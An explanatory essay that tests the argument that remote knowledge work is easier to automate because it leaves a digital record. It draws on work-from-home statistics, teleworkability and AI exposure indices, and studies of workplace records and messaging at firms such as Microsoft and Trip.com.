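# Does the digital trace of remote knowledge work make it easier to automate?

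## The claim and its premises

Remote work is paid work that people do away from their employer's premises on some or all working days. Much of it passes through email, chat, shared documents, ticketing systems and video calls, which store a good part of it. The digital trace of work is the lasting record it leaves in digital systems. Since about 2023, economists and journalists have argued that artificial intelligence (AI) will take over remote jobs sooner than other jobs. One version of the argument is that by doing everything through software, remote workers have left a trace that shows how to do their jobs, and that a machine can learn from it.

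An imaginary support agent answers a bank's customers by live chat from home. The system logs when she signs in. Each customer opens a ticket, a numbered file on one problem that collects the whole conversation, the help article she opened, the refund she entered and the category she picked when she closed it. The customer may add a rating. Between chats she messages a colleague about an odd case, and in the afternoon she joins a team call that the software records and transcribes. By evening she has produced dozens of examples, each with a question, a response and a result. But there is no record of her guess, from one man's odd phrasing, that a fraudster was coaching him, or of her phone call to a former colleague to ask which of two rules the bank really enforces.

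In *AI and Remote Work*, Poleg describes how customer support moved from personal contact to phone calls and then to chat, and argues that remote collaboration in general leaves a digital "paper trail" for most work activities. The organisation scholar Paul Leonardi calls such by-products "digital exhaust".

### Exposure, adoption, automation and job loss

AI exposure is the estimated share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up. Adoption means a firm or worker uses AI. Automation means a machine does a task that a person used to do. Job loss means fewer people work in an occupation.

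At the bank, exposure, adoption, automation and job loss can each occur without the next. Its support staff may have a high exposure score before the bank has bought any AI. If it then gives them a tool that drafts replies, it has adopted AI, but people still answer every chat. Automation begins when a bot closes password-reset tickets by itself. Whether anyone loses a job depends on what the bank does with the hours it saves and how many more customers write in once answers come instantly.

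Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, Oxford professors of AI and work and of machine learning, calculated in 2013 that recent advances exposed 47% of US jobs. In *Generative AI and the Future of Work* (2023), they warn against judging a job by the fraction of its tasks that machines can do. Demand for lamplighters collapsed after engineers put a switch in each electric streetlight and later controlled the lights from substations. A count of automatable tasks would have rated the job safe, because nobody ever built a robot that carried a ladder and climbed lampposts.

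Frey and Osborne also describe adoption without automation. For example, an AI assistant made customer service staff 14% more productive, with the largest gains among novices. Automation also need not reduce employment. Cheaper copy editing might make books cheaper and create other jobs in publishing. After satellite navigation had made taxi drivers' knowledge of the streets less valuable, Uber's entry into a city increased competition and lowered drivers' hourly earnings by 10%, but did not reduce the number of jobs. The claim about the digital trace concerns only automation, meaning how hard it is to hand a task to a machine, so figures on AI use or hiring are indirect evidence about it.

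### How much work is remote

In 1965, full days worked from home made up less than half a percent of paid workdays in the United States. The share was 7.2% in 2019, jumped to 61.5% in May 2020 and had settled at about 28% by mid-2023, according to *The Evolution of Work from Home* (Barrero, Bloom and Davis, 2023). It was about 26% in July 2026, according to *SWAA September 2026 Updates* (Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). Over the preceding year, 12% of full-time employees worked entirely from home, 26% split the week (hybrid) and 62% worked entirely on site.

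Official figures are lower, partly because they measure something different. The 22.6% in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *22.6 percent of workers teleworked in March 2026* (2026) includes anyone who worked at home for pay at any point in the survey week. In the Bureau's 2025 averages, only 10.5% of people at work did all their hours at home. Remote work made up 15.5% of all hours worked that year, according to Bureau data.

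Definitions explain only part of the gap. Decker (2026), in *How Many People Work From Home?*, argues that online surveys such as the one behind the 26% figure attract people who do more of their work online. The survey evidence implies that about a fifth of workers in food and accommodation work from home, even though the sector employs many cooks and hotel maids. Decker prefers time diaries, in which people list everything they did in the past 24 hours, and these give about 20% of workdays. Decker's objection to online surveys is a good one, and Barrero and colleagues warn that their own sample may lean towards the technically savvy. The 7.2% figure for 2019 also comes from time diaries, and comparing it with the 20% shows that remote work has nearly tripled since then, whereas the usual comparison shows it more than tripling. A fair summary is that Americans work from home on a fifth to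 a quarter of workdays.

Remote hiring is not declining either. Remote job postings rose 33% in the third quarter of 2026, the third consecutive quarterly rise, though most of the openings favour experienced workers, according to Scripps News' *Remote jobs are booming again. Here's where the openings are* (2026). But postings are only advertisements, and an employer can advertise more remote jobs while automating particular tasks within them.

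### What its holders have said

Frey and Osborne state the claim most strongly. They write that AI may now be able to replace people in many virtual settings, and conclude that "if a task can be done remotely, it can also be automated." Their draft was softer. In Tech.co's 2023 press report, *Remote Jobs Are the Most at Risk From AI, Experts Claim*, Frey's wording was that such a task "can also be potentially automated". The rest of the published article is closer to the draft. Frey and Osborne expect telemarketers, travel agents and call-centre operators to vanish, but they also expect firms to keep AI away from long-standing customer relationships because the models make things up. They call it a mistake to think of generative AI, "in its current form", as an automation technology. These qualifications depend on the error rates of 2023, but their reasoning for the stronger claim does not.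 They reason that language models can now hold a conversation but have no bodies, so the work left for people is work that requires physical presence.

Nicholas Bloom, a Stanford economist and a co-author of the remote-work surveys above, makes the same point from the worker's side. He said in Business Insider's *Fully remote workers are at the highest risk of being replaced by* (2023) that the best protection is "a role that requires some in-person interaction, even if that's every other month". Such a role can involve meeting co-workers, managing or mentoring in person, which AI cannot do. Bloom limited the threat to repetitive, fully remote work such as call centres, data entry and payroll, and thought AI more likely to help hybrid workers than to replace them. *WFH guru Nick Bloom says A.I. is already coming for fully remote* (Thier, 2023) reported that in August 2023 he gave the threatened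 jobs three to five years, a window that opened in August 2026. By December 2023 he was saying five to ten years.

A visit every other month might not protect anyone from automation, although in-person contact does make remote staff better at their work. In *The Value of One Office Day a Month*, Aksoy, Bloom and colleagues randomly assigned 248 customer-service employees either to stay fully remote or to spend one day a month in the office together. Those with the office day later handled 7.8% more calls per hour. But the calls still took place remotely, so an employer could automate them and keep a few people for mentoring.

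None of these statements depends on records. Bloom's reason is that "If this was a Zoom call, I could almost just about be AI", which would be just as true of an unrecorded call. Frey and Osborne come closer when they expect companies to tune customer-service bots on real customer inquiries, with examples of effective responses. Remote workers may have "unwittingly paved the way" for the automation of their own jobs, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Your Remote Job May Help AI Replace You*, but in the study it discusses, *Organizational Technology Ladders* (2025), Schubert attributes the link to firms' investment in technology skills. The argument that digital traces make remote work easier to automate therefore has to be built from separate claims.

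### Five premises and a conclusion

Set out in full, the argument runs:

1. Work that people can do from home runs through digital channels.
2. Software records what runs through those channels.
3. The record holds what is needed to do the work.
4. AI systems can learn the work from the record.
5. Someone is able and allowed to use the record.

Therefore remote work is easier to automate than similar office work.

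The argument needs all five premises, and each can fail separately. People worked from home long before the channels were digital. Barrero and colleagues recall that in the 1970s it often meant taking home a briefcase of paperwork. A video call can run through software and leave no record except its date and length. The support agent's tickets show that she refused a transfer, but perhaps not that she suspected fraud. An AI system might copy her phrasing but miss her judgement. The bank may have a perfect archive but be unable to use it because of privacy law, its contracts or disorganised storage.

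Most of these premises can be partly true. A record that holds nine-tenths of what a task requires may be enough for password resets but useless for fraud cases, so the argument can hold for only part of a job.

The conclusion also requires remote work to leave a fuller or more useful record than similar office work does, and office work has gone digital too. *Remote Work from the Office* (Emanuel and Harrington, 2026), which surveyed 1,835 college-educated American workers in September 2026, found that people spend roughly half of their in-office days entirely on video calls or working alone. About 37% had attended at least one virtual meeting when every participant was in the same office that day. If the support agent's colleague does the same job from a desk at headquarters, his tickets look exactly like hers. The difference is in the talk around the desk, such as questions to a neighbor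 or advice from a passing supervisor. At home, some of that talk becomes typed messages and some of it stops happening. The extra trace that remote work adds is therefore much smaller than the whole trace of a remote job, and only the extra part supports the conclusion.

### Three rival explanations

Remote jobs might be easier to automate even if nobody ever used the digital records of the work. To tell the possible explanations apart, we need to ask what else would follow if each were true.

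If the digital trace makes work easier to automate, then among employers with the same kind of job, the same software and the same means of checking results, those with fuller archives should automate sooner. A bank with ten years of labelled chats should automate before a new bank with none, and a bank that deletes its transcripts every month should fall behind. Location should matter only through the record, so a call centre that records every call in an office should be as easy to automate as one that records every call its staff take at home. There is some reason to think that records can matter even when the work isn't remote. Frey and Osborne recount that developers of driverless cars collected vast amounts of data on drivers' actions in city traffic and used it to predict what a human would do.

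The simplest rival explanation is that remote work is easier to automate because of the channel it goes through. The support agent reaches her customers through a chat window, and an AI system can type into the same window, open the same ticket and enter the same refund, whether or not the bank kept last year's conversations. In Poleg's example, companies introduced chat so that one person could handle several customers at once, and the same interface now lets a bot handle millions. If the channel is what matters, a start-up with no archive can automate its support as readily as an old bank, provided the AI is already competent from its general training. Deleting records would then not protect the agent's job, but moving it to a counter would do so immediately, however good the transcripts.

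Remote work may also be easier to automate because employers tended to send home the jobs whose results they could check. Barrero and colleagues observed in 2023 that in fully remote jobs the employer can typically monitor the work or assess the product easily. If a manager can check a result from a distance, a program often can too. An AI system can then practise against a score in training, with few or no human examples, and its mistakes can be caught in use. If this is what matters, payroll should be automated before bereavement counselling by video, even if the counselling service has recorded every session and the payroll office has kept only the final figures. When two jobs use the same channel and have equally full records, the one whose answers are easier to check should be easier to automate.

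The last possibility is that remote work and automation share a common cause. Work that consists of handling text and numbers on a computer is easy to do from home and easy for a language model to do, and there may be no other connection between the two. In that case, moving a job home would not make it easier to automate. Two payroll clerks in the same firm, one at home and one in the office, would lose the same tasks at the same time, even if the one at home had left twice as much of a digital record. The content of the work would also matter more than whether it is done through a digital channel. A crane operator who works from another city by joystick and screen uses a digital channel all day, but the job still depends on perception and movement, so it should take longer to automate than the payroll clerk's.

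One pattern in the 2026 survey is better explained by a common cause than by the digital trace. Barrero and colleagues find that hybrid workers, who also earn the most, use generative AI the most, and fully on-site employees use it the least. If the trace drove AI use, fully remote workers should use it the most, since more of their working week goes through recorded channels. The evidence is weak, because a worker who uses AI has not been replaced by it, and well-paid hybrid staff may have more freedom to experiment.

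## What "can be done from home" measures

The argument about the digital trace starts from work that people can do from home, which is more than the work they actually do there. Economists call an occupation or task teleworkable if people could do it entirely from home, and they judge this from descriptions of jobs. The best-known estimate was published in 2020, when governments were closing workplaces during the COVID-19 pandemic. *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?*, by the economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman, estimated that 37% of US jobs could be done entirely from home. Those jobs paid 46% of all US wages, so their average pay was about 45% higher than that of other jobs.

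### How Dingel and Neiman sorted occupations

Their data came from O*NET, a database on nearly 1,000 occupations that the US Department of Labor sponsors. Part of it comes from surveys in which workers report, on scales from 1 to 5, how often they meet certain conditions and how important certain activities are to the job. No question covers working from home, so Dingel and Neiman used other answers as a substitute. Their procedure has four steps:

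1. Put every occupation in the "suitable for home" group.
2. Compare its workers' answers with a list of cutoffs.
3. Move the occupation to the "unsuitable" group if it crosses even one cutoff.
4. Add up the jobs and wages in the occupations that remain.

The disqualifying conditions include the following:

- The average worker uses email less than once a month.
- The average worker deals with violent people at least once a week.
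- Most workers are outdoors every day.
- The job consists mainly of walking or running.
- Operating vehicles or equipment is very important.
- Inspecting equipment, structures or materials is very important.
- Performing for the public, or working directly with it, is very important.

An occupation doesn't count as work that can be done from home if its average score reaches 4 out of 5 for working with the public or falls below 3 for email, according to a Bureau of Labor Statistics table of the cutoffs.

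Almost every condition is about a worker's body or surroundings. Only the email condition requires digital systems, and one message a month satisfies it. A bookkeeper who kept paper ledgers at her kitchen table and emailed her employer once a month would pass. The 37% therefore gives little direct support to the premise that work people can do from home runs through digital channels, although most of it surely does. Economists at the Bureau of Labor Statistics later revised the rule in a way that fits the premise better. They dropped the condition about the public, added cutoffs for conflict and dealing with angry people, and required a score of at least 3 for working with computers, for sitting, and for working indoors in a controlled environment.

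### A schoolteacher and a travel agent

Dingel and Neiman's test classifies a job as one that can be done from home unless it crosses one of several cutoffs, and kindergarten teaching crosses none. The average kindergarten teacher uses email, works mostly indoors, does not face violence every week and has no vehicle to drive or machinery to inspect. Teaching other people's children does not meet the condition about working with the public, for which O*NET's examples are serving customers in restaurants and shops and receiving clients or guests. The test does not measure whether five-year-olds can learn from someone on a screen.

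Most other teachers pass too, although the Economics Observatory points out that hardly any had taught from home before the pandemic. Teachers did work from home when schools closed, so in a narrow sense Dingel and Neiman were right. But Hansen, Lambert and colleagues (2026), in *Remote Work Across Jobs, Companies and Space*, write that by anecdotal accounts this was very taxing on staff, and that schools abandoned it as soon as normal classes resumed. Kindergarten teaching is now among the jobs with the lowest share of advertisements offering remote work. For teachers, "can be done from home" meant that the work could continue in some form during an emergency, not necessarily that it could be done well.

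Travel agents fail the test, even though they work indoors with a telephone and a computer. Hansen and colleagues call this classification very inaccurate, because about a third of advertisements for travel agents offered remote work both before and after the pandemic. They find the same problem with advertising sales agents and with interpreters and translators. For travel agents, the most likely cause is the condition about the public, which treats customers on the telephone the same as customers at a counter. Software can answer calls but can't be physically present at a counter, so the difference matters a great deal for automation.

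Holgersen, Jia and Svenkerud (2021), in *Who and how many can work from home*, used a different method and estimated that 38% of Norwegian jobs could be done at home. They paid online raters to read the standard international description of each occupation and judge whether people could do its tasks at home. The match with the American 37% suggests that the general size is right, though part of the match is luck because Norway has a different mix of jobs. Both methods rely on descriptions of work, without observing people doing it.

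### What employers advertise

Job advertisements give evidence of what employers will actually offer. Hansen and colleagues analysed nearly 600 million of them, posted between January 2014 and June 2026 in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. They had three people read each of 10,000 short passages from advertisements and decide whether it offered at least one remote day a week, then trained a small language model on the 30,000 answers. The model classified passages with 98% accuracy, about as well as much larger models and at less than 1% of their cost. A keyword search would have misled them, because an advertisement may mention a "home office" that is the company's headquarters, or an oil well in a remote location.

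The results overlap only partly with Dingel and Neiman's groups. In the occupations they call suitable for working from home, an average of 16% of US job advertisements in 2025 offered remote work, and individual occupations ranged from almost none to 59%. In the unsuitable occupations, the average was 4% and the highest share was 38%.

Much of the difference is between employers. In 2022 the aerospace manufacturers Lockheed Martin and Boeing each offered remote work in roughly half of their advertisements for managers. By 2025 Lockheed Martin offered it in nearly all of them and Boeing in about 10%. Across 31,636 US employers, differences between broad industries account for only 9% of the variation in how much remote work companies advertise. Hansen and colleagues conclude that for many occupations, treating suitability for remote work as a technological limit is misleading, because it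 depends on how an employer chooses to design jobs and run the organisation.

These choices matter for the claim about the digital trace. A manager at Lockheed Martin and a manager at Boeing may have similar tasks, but if one of them works at home, more of that manager's conversations may pass through software that keeps them. Comparing the two would be a way to separate the effect of the record from the effect of the work itself. Dingel and Neiman give all managers a single score, so their measure can't be used to make this comparison.

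Job advertisements can undercount remote work because an employer may allow it without mentioning it. That is probably one reason why only 9 to 10% of US advertisements offered remote work in mid-2026, when Americans were working from home on a fifth to a quarter of workdays. The count also treats a job with one remote day a week the same as a fully remote job, though the two could leave very different digital records.

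### Counting tasks instead of occupations

Matthew Barnett of Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, classified work by task rather than by occupation. He had GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model released in 2024, label every task that O*NET lists under each occupation as remote or not. A task counted as remote if a person could do it entirely from home with digital tools, a computer and an internet connection. Barnett checked a small random sample of the labels by hand and found them accurate.

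About 34% of tasks came out as remote, which looks close to Dingel and Neiman's 37%. But the five most important tasks were all remote in only 13% of occupations, and the three most important were all remote in 18%.

The gap between 37% and 13% has several causes. Barnett's explanation is that Dingel and Neiman wanted to know what people could do at home during a pandemic, when people accepted lower standards, whereas he wanted to predict which tasks AI agents with control of a computer might soon automate. For example, doctors who switched to video appointments kept working but may have given worse care. Teaching fits his explanation equally well.

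Dingel and Neiman presume that people can do an occupation at home unless a survey answer rules it out, whereas Barnett's stricter count requires each of five tasks to qualify separately. One task that needs a person on site is therefore enough to exclude the occupation. Laboratory managers would be excluded if four of their tasks were writing reports, planning budgets, ordering supplies and scheduling staff at a computer, but the fifth was inspecting the laboratory.

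The two figures also have different units. The 37% is a share of jobs, so an occupation with a million workers counts a hundred times as much as one with ten thousand, while the 13% is a share of occupations, each counted once. Barnett describes the 37% as a share of occupations, which makes the two figures look more comparable than they are.

His numbers do show how remote tasks are spread across occupations. If 34% of the important tasks were remote and they were scattered at random, all five tasks would be remote in about 0.5% of occupations (0.34⁵). If remote tasks never shared an occupation with other tasks, the share would be 34%. The actual share is 13%, so remote tasks cluster strongly, but many occupations mix them with tasks that need someone present. For those occupations, classifying the whole job as remote or not is a poor guide to what a machine could take over.

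Barnett's measure is the best suited of these to questions about automation, but it cannot be used to distinguish between the rival explanations. His definition of a remote task nearly describes what an AI agent with a computer could attempt, so it assumes that remote work is easier to automate because it is done through a computer. Barnett estimated that automating all remote tasks would at least double the size of the US economy, and his calculation does not depend on whether anyone recorded how people did them.

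### How researchers estimate AI exposure

Most estimates of AI exposure also start from O*NET. The International Labour Organization's research brief *Workers’ exposure to AI* (2026) describes how economists build the main indices.

Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans scored occupations by the human abilities they use. They took expert assessments of progress in areas of AI such as image recognition and language modelling. Online workers then rated how closely each area related to abilities listed in O*NET, such as oral comprehension, inductive reasoning and arm-hand steadiness. An occupation's score is an average over its abilities, weighted by their importance. Suppose AI relates to oral comprehension at 0.8 and to arm-hand steadiness at 0.1. An occupation that gives them importance weights of 4 and 2 scores (4 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.1) ÷ 6, or about 0.57. If the weights are reversed, the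 score is 0.33, so a call-centre agent scores higher than a watchmaker.

Tyna Eloundou and colleagues had a language model judge whether AI could cut the time needed for each O*NET task by at least half while doing it at least as well as a person. An occupation's exposure is the fraction of its tasks that pass, so if 12 of 20 pass, the score is about 60%. A task counts the same whether AI would do it alone or only help someone do it faster, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean that the job is easy to automate. The ILO also warns that language models may overestimate their own abilities, and that their judgements are based on patterns in text, without grounding in how workplaces operate. Eloundou and colleagues first published their ratings in 2023, so the scores describe much weaker models than those in use now.

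Newer indices add data on what people use AI for. Massenkoff and McCrory, who work at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, introduced a measure called observed exposure in *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026). It combines data on real use with estimates of what language models could do, and gives more weight to automated uses. Computer programmers had the highest score, with 74.5% of their tasks covered, followed by customer service representatives at 70.1% and data entry specialists at 67.1%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new study shows AI is nowhere near its theoretical job disruption*. The tasks of cooks, lifeguards and bartenders barely appeared in the data.

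Observed use is firmer evidence than a prediction, but it is biased toward occupations whose work is already done through software, because people use Claude through a computer or telephone. The data also cover only one company's models, and they measure adoption, not automation.

### Where the indices disagree

The choice of index can reverse the picture of which jobs are at risk. The ILO compares several by their correlation with wages, which can run from −1 (the best-paid jobs are always the least exposed) to +1 (they are always the most exposed):

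| Index | Basis | Correlation with wages |
|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne | Experts' judgement of whole occupations, before generative AI | −0.56 |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2018) | Crowd ratings of work suited to machine learning | −0.07 |
| Webb (2020) | Wording shared by AI patents and task descriptions | 0.27 |
| Eloundou and colleagues | A language model's ratings of tasks | 0.42 |
| Felten and colleagues | AI progress matched to human abilities | 0.54 |

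The experts Frey and Osborne consulted assumed that machines would remain unable to do creative, social and non-routine thinking, so the study rated low-paid routine work as the most exposed to automation. Later researchers ranked writing, analysis and reasoning among the most exposed.

Because remote jobs pay more on average, this reversal also changes how exposed they look. Many of them would have seemed relatively safe by the indices of the 2010s, and they now seem exposed mainly because AI learned to handle language. This is a problem for a simple version of the trace argument, since offices were already full of email and shared files in the 2010s. A defender could reasonably answer that language models were the first machines able to use such records, but then the AI's capability matters at least as much as the existence of the records.

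Measures of exposure also differ from measures of use. In a 2026 review of research on AI and employment, Brookings, a research institute in Washington, notes that several clerical and office administration occupations rank high on potential exposure but low on current use. Anthropic's observed exposure measure, which draws on actual use, ranks data entry third, so such measures can also disagree with each other. Offices have kept clerical forms and files for decades, so if a long record were enough to bring AI in, clerical occupations should rank high on use by every measure.

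### The overlap between remote work and exposure

Researchers using different measures find that occupations with more remote work also tend to be more exposed to recent AI. The clearest figure comes from *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026), which ranks 683 occupations by the share of job advertisements offering remote work in 2021 and 2022, using data from Hansen and colleagues, and again by Eloundou and colleagues' AI exposure scores. The rank correlation is 0.77, where 1 would mean an identical order and 0 no relationship. Software developers, technical writers and management consultants are near the top of both rankings, and electricians, janitors and construction labourers are near the bottom. Lambert and Schindler use the overlap to argue that studies that attribute a fall in junior hiring to AI may be detecting an effect of remote work.

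The correlation is high but has many exceptions. In a linear version of the comparison, remote work accounts for half of the variation in exposure. Lambert and Schindler left out several groups of occupations, including all of education. Teaching scores high on most exposure indices, according to the ILO, but job advertisements for teachers rarely offer remote work, so including teachers would probably have lowered the correlation.

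Gallacher's 2024 working paper, *Remote Work and AI*, compared Dingel and Neiman's classification with Felten and colleagues' AI exposure index across 646 US occupations. His estimates imply that an occupation with an average exposure score, 0, has about a one in four chance of being suitable for working from home. At a score of 1, well above average, the chance is nearly three in four.

Gallacher then added a measure of complementarity by Carlo Pizzinelli and colleagues, which estimates how likely AI is to support the people in an occupation instead of replacing them. On its own, complementarity had no clear relationship with remote work, but among occupations with equal exposure, those that could be done from home had lower complementarity. Most occupations score between about 0.3 and 0.8 on the complementarity scale. A 0.1 increase was associated with a reduction of about a third in the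 odds that an occupation could be done from home. His examples are customer service, where AI might take over a remote job entirely, and surgery, where it might help plan an operation that still needs a surgeon in the room.

Of all the evidence from occupation scores, this result comes closest to supporting the claim that remote work is easier to automate, but it is fragile. Gallacher calls the draft preliminary, and the relationship disappears when he groups the occupations into 22 broad categories. Across industries, the relationship is positive but disappears once he controls for income. More seriously, Pizzinelli and colleagues built their complementarity score partly from O*NET answers about face-to-face discussion, physical closeness to others and work outdoors. Jobs that involve a lot of these are hard to do from home almost by definition, so some of the negative relationship comes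 from how the score was built.

### Why the correlation cannot settle the question

The correlation of 0.77 between remote work and exposure doesn't show why the two go together. Accountants, for example, rank high on both. That could be because their past files show how to do the work (the trace), because an AI system can use the same software (the channel), or because accounting consists of text and numbers (a common cause). The correlation also can't rule out that employers send home the jobs whose results are easy to check. Brookings similarly warns that, in employment data, suitability for remote work is one of several differences between occupations that could be mistaken for an effect of AI.

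Some of the overlap may also come from the data. Gallacher's two main measures both rely on O*NET, so the same workers' answers affect both. If welders report that their job requires steady hands and handling equipment, those answers count against welding being possible from home and also lower its AI exposure score. Lambert and Schindler's 0.77 is largely free of this problem because their remote work measure comes from job advertisements, and only their exposure scores use O*NET tasks. It is therefore better evidence that the overlap is real, but no better evidence of its cause.

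The exposure indices would also miss much of what the trace argument predicts. Eloundou and colleagues' language model rated short descriptions of tasks without any information about an employer's files. A bank with ten years of labelled customer chats and a new bank with none get the same score for their support staff, even if the archive makes automation much easier at the older bank. Records may have some effect on the scores, because language models learned from text that people had put online, including a great deal of programmers' code. But that record is public, and programmers could publish code from an office as easily as from home.

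None of the measures of teleworkability covers whether the work leaves a record. A psychotherapist who sees clients by video and keeps only brief notes works remotely but leaves little that a machine could learn from. A warehouse worker whose handheld scanner logs the time and place of every item leaves a detailed record of a job that nobody can do from home. The therapist's kind of work counts as remote by Dingel and Neiman's rule, by Barnett's labels and in Hansen and colleagues' advertisements, and the warehouse worker's does not. The trace argument depends on the records, though, and here the job that can't be done from home leaves the more detailed one.

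## What remote work records

The warehouse worker's scanner log and the psychotherapist's brief notes are both digital traces, but a machine could learn very different things from them because they capture different parts of the work. A record may contain finished outputs, communication, metadata (who did something, when and for how long), or a step-by-step log of what happened on a screen. One ticket at the support agent's bank combines several of these.

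### Outputs, communication, metadata and steps

A finished output is whatever the worker delivers or files, such as a refund, a report or a piece of code. If the system stores it with the request that prompted it, the pair is a worked example. From thousands of these, a machine can learn what a good answer to a given request looks like, but not how the worker arrived at it. Some systems also store what happened to the output later. *The Power of Proximity to Coworkers* (Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais, 2026) studied software engineers at a Fortune 500 online retailer. About 15% of the engineers' code changes added files that someone deleted within six months. Engineers immediately reversed 3.5% of changes in full, usually because the change had caused an emergency. A machine could treat those reversals as signs of bad code without anyone labelling them. The deletions are a weaker sign, because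 the firm may have abandoned a feature.

Communication, which includes emails, chat messages, comments on documents and transcripts of calls, contains questions, corrections and sometimes reasons that outputs usually leave out. At the retailer, colleagues must review each change to important code before it goes live, and they type comments on particular lines. Emanuel and colleagues hired outside software engineers to rate 5,377 of these comments, and the raters judged that 51% explained the reasoning behind the suggestion. A machine trained on the comments would therefore get a suggestion without a reason about half the time, even though one manager described asking senior staff to include their reasoning.

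Metadata records the circumstances of work but not its content. Software could learn from a year of metadata which colleague usually settles disputed refunds, how long a claim takes and who has too much to do. That would help it send a ticket to the right person, but not answer it. Even simple facts can be hard to recover from metadata. Bloom, Han and Liang (2022), in *How Hybrid Working From Home Works Out*, used logs of the VPN, the secure connection to company servers, to estimate how long staff of the travel company Trip.com worked at home. They surveyed 107 employees and found that people used the VPN for only about 75% of the time they were working at home, so the researchers counted each logged hour as an hour and twenty minutes of work.

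A record of step-by-step activity, meaning clicks, keystrokes and screen contents in order, comes closest to watching someone work. A log of the support agent's screen might show that before every large refund she opens the customer's account, scrolls through three months of payments and closes the page. The ticket would not show this habit. A machine could learn the procedure from the log, but it would have to infer what she was looking for. Many business systems log some steps, such as which pages a worker opened, but a full record usually requires the employer to install extra software, as Meta did to capture its employees' keystrokes. The premise that software records whatever passes through digital channels is therefore much more reliable for outputs and messages than for the steps between them.

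### Zuboff and the electronic text

The idea that computers record work as a by-product is older than widespread remote work. Shoshana Zuboff, an American scholar of technology and work, set it out in *In the Age of the Smart Machine* (1988). According to her website, the book draws on long studies of offices, factories and other workplaces that had recently moved to computers. She coined the word "informate" to describe how computers, unlike earlier machines, produce information about a process while carrying it out. This information builds up into what she called the "electronic text", in which people can read much of an organisation's work.

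One of her examples is a paper mill where workers had judged the pulp by feeling and smelling it. After the mill introduced a computerised control system, they had to judge it from patterns in the data, and many distrusted the numbers. In *What Have we Learned from the Smart Machine?*, Burton-Jones reconstructs her theory from the book and traces three dilemmas that followed. Workers had to find a new basis for their knowledge. Those who became good at reading the data could understand the process better than their managers, which threatened the managers' authority. Managers then tended to use the system to control workers rather than to help them learn.

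Zuboff's theory puts automation and the record in nearly the opposite order from the argument about the digital trace. She wrote that "Automation is a necessary but not sufficient condition for informating", so in her account a machine takes over part of a process and a record follows. In the trace argument, the record comes first, and a machine uses it to take over more of the work. Zuboff also had people in mind as the learners, rather than machines. She hoped firms would use the electronic text to widen jobs, but found that most were more interested in automation.

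Zuboff's evidence also gives reasons to doubt that such records are complete. Someone at one site told her, "The system can't give you the heartbeat of the plant." A bank employee complained that the new systems had taken away experienced bankers' "smell for errors". Some foremen altered the data because they did not trust their managers to interpret it correctly, so a machine that learned from those records would have learned the foremen's version of events. The mill workers were on site throughout, so Zuboff's theory gives no reason to expect that a record depends on working from home.

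### Leonardi's digital exhaust

The clearest link to remote work is in Paul Leonardi's essay *COVID‐19 and the New Technologies of Organizing* (2020), written a few months into the pandemic. Leonardi estimated that most office staff conducted slightly more than 50% of their communication through digital channels, recorded roughly 25% of their meetings, and documented how they had approached a task about 10% of the time. By contrast, pandemic remote workers were doing nearly all of these things through technology that created timestamped logs. The figures come from Leonardi's own research, and the essay gives no sample or method for them.

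The comparison is weaker than it looks because a timestamped log of a meeting need not include the conversation. The rise from 25% of meetings to nearly all of them therefore does not mean that firms kept nearly everything people said. The 10% figure matters most for automation, since a machine would need a written account of how someone approached a task. But people can do a task in logged software without writing down how they did it, and the essay gives no evidence that they wrote more explanations once they were at home.

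The office baseline has probably risen since then as well. If the 2026 survey is right that college-educated workers now spend about half of their office days on video calls or working alone, the office share of digital communication is likely well above 50%.

The AI in Leonardi's essay predicts how employees will behave and does not do their tasks. Suppose someone logs in late, spends unusually little time in the company's information portal and says almost nothing in a Zoom meeting. Each log means little alone, but when combined, followed over time and compared with other people's, the logs may suggest that the employee is disconnecting from the organisation. Leonardi calls the combined record a digital footprint. An employer could use it to guess who will resign without learning anything about how to do that person's job.

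According to Leonardi's earlier research, some employees who realised their firm could see these patterns deliberately left misleading ones, while others worked longer hours to look busy in the data and burned out. Both reactions resemble those of Zuboff's foremen, and both make metadata a worse guide to the work. These reactions probably matter less for finished outputs, because a customer or colleague has to be able to use them.

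### More typing after the move home

Pandemic data offer a way to test whether remote work adds to the record. The largest study of a single company, *The effects of remote work on collaboration among information workers* (Yang, Holtz and colleagues), covers the emails, messages, calls and meetings of more than 61,000 Microsoft employees in the United States before and after the company sent everyone home in March 2020. About 18% of Microsoft's employees were already working remotely, and the researchers used them to separate the effects of remote work from those of the pandemic. For example, if people already at home began sending ten more emails a week and people newly sent home began sending fifteen more, the pandemic would account for ten of the fifteen and remote work for the other five.

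Using this method, Yang and colleagues found that remote work increased email, instant messaging and the hours people spent on unscheduled calls, but cut total hours in meetings and calls by 5%. People talked less and typed more, so a larger share of their communication was in a form that software stores. The share of time they spent collaborating with colleagues in other groups fell by about a quarter.

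The researchers had only metadata, not the content of the messages, according to the University of California, Berkeley's release *When everyone works remotely, communication and collaboration suffer, study finds* (2021). They could see that people sent more messages, but not whether the messages held what people used to say aloud. Based on earlier research on written and spoken communication, Yang and colleagues suspect that the change made complex information harder to convey. If so, the record at Microsoft grew longer while people managed to explain less to each other.

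The Trip.com study gives a cleaner test because it was a randomised experiment. In 2021 the company ran a trial of hybrid work with 1,612 engineers, marketing staff and finance staff. Those with odd-numbered birthdays could work from home on Wednesdays and Fridays, while those with even-numbered birthdays stayed in the office all week. The first group used the company's internal messaging system 12.7% more. The increase was 19.3% on Fridays, but it was also 10.7% on Tuesdays, when both groups were in the office.

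The Tuesday figure is unlikely to reflect conversations left over from a home day, because everyone had also been in the office on Monday. Employees told the researchers that they had got used to asking simple questions about code, products or customers by message instead of in person. Zoom use in the two participating divisions also doubled from its pre-pandemic level, partly because of meetings between people on different floors of the same building, while it stayed fairly flat in other divisions. Working from home therefore added to the record even on days when nobody was at home, so comparing home days with office days would have missed part of the effect.

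Leonardi's figures imply that the digital share of communication nearly doubled when people left the office. At Trip.com, permission to work from home raised messaging by about an eighth. The two increases are not strictly comparable, because Trip.com's staff used the option only about one day a week, and fully remote staff would probably have changed their habits more. But both groups at Trip.com were already using the messaging system heavily for work, so the company had most of the record before anyone worked from home.

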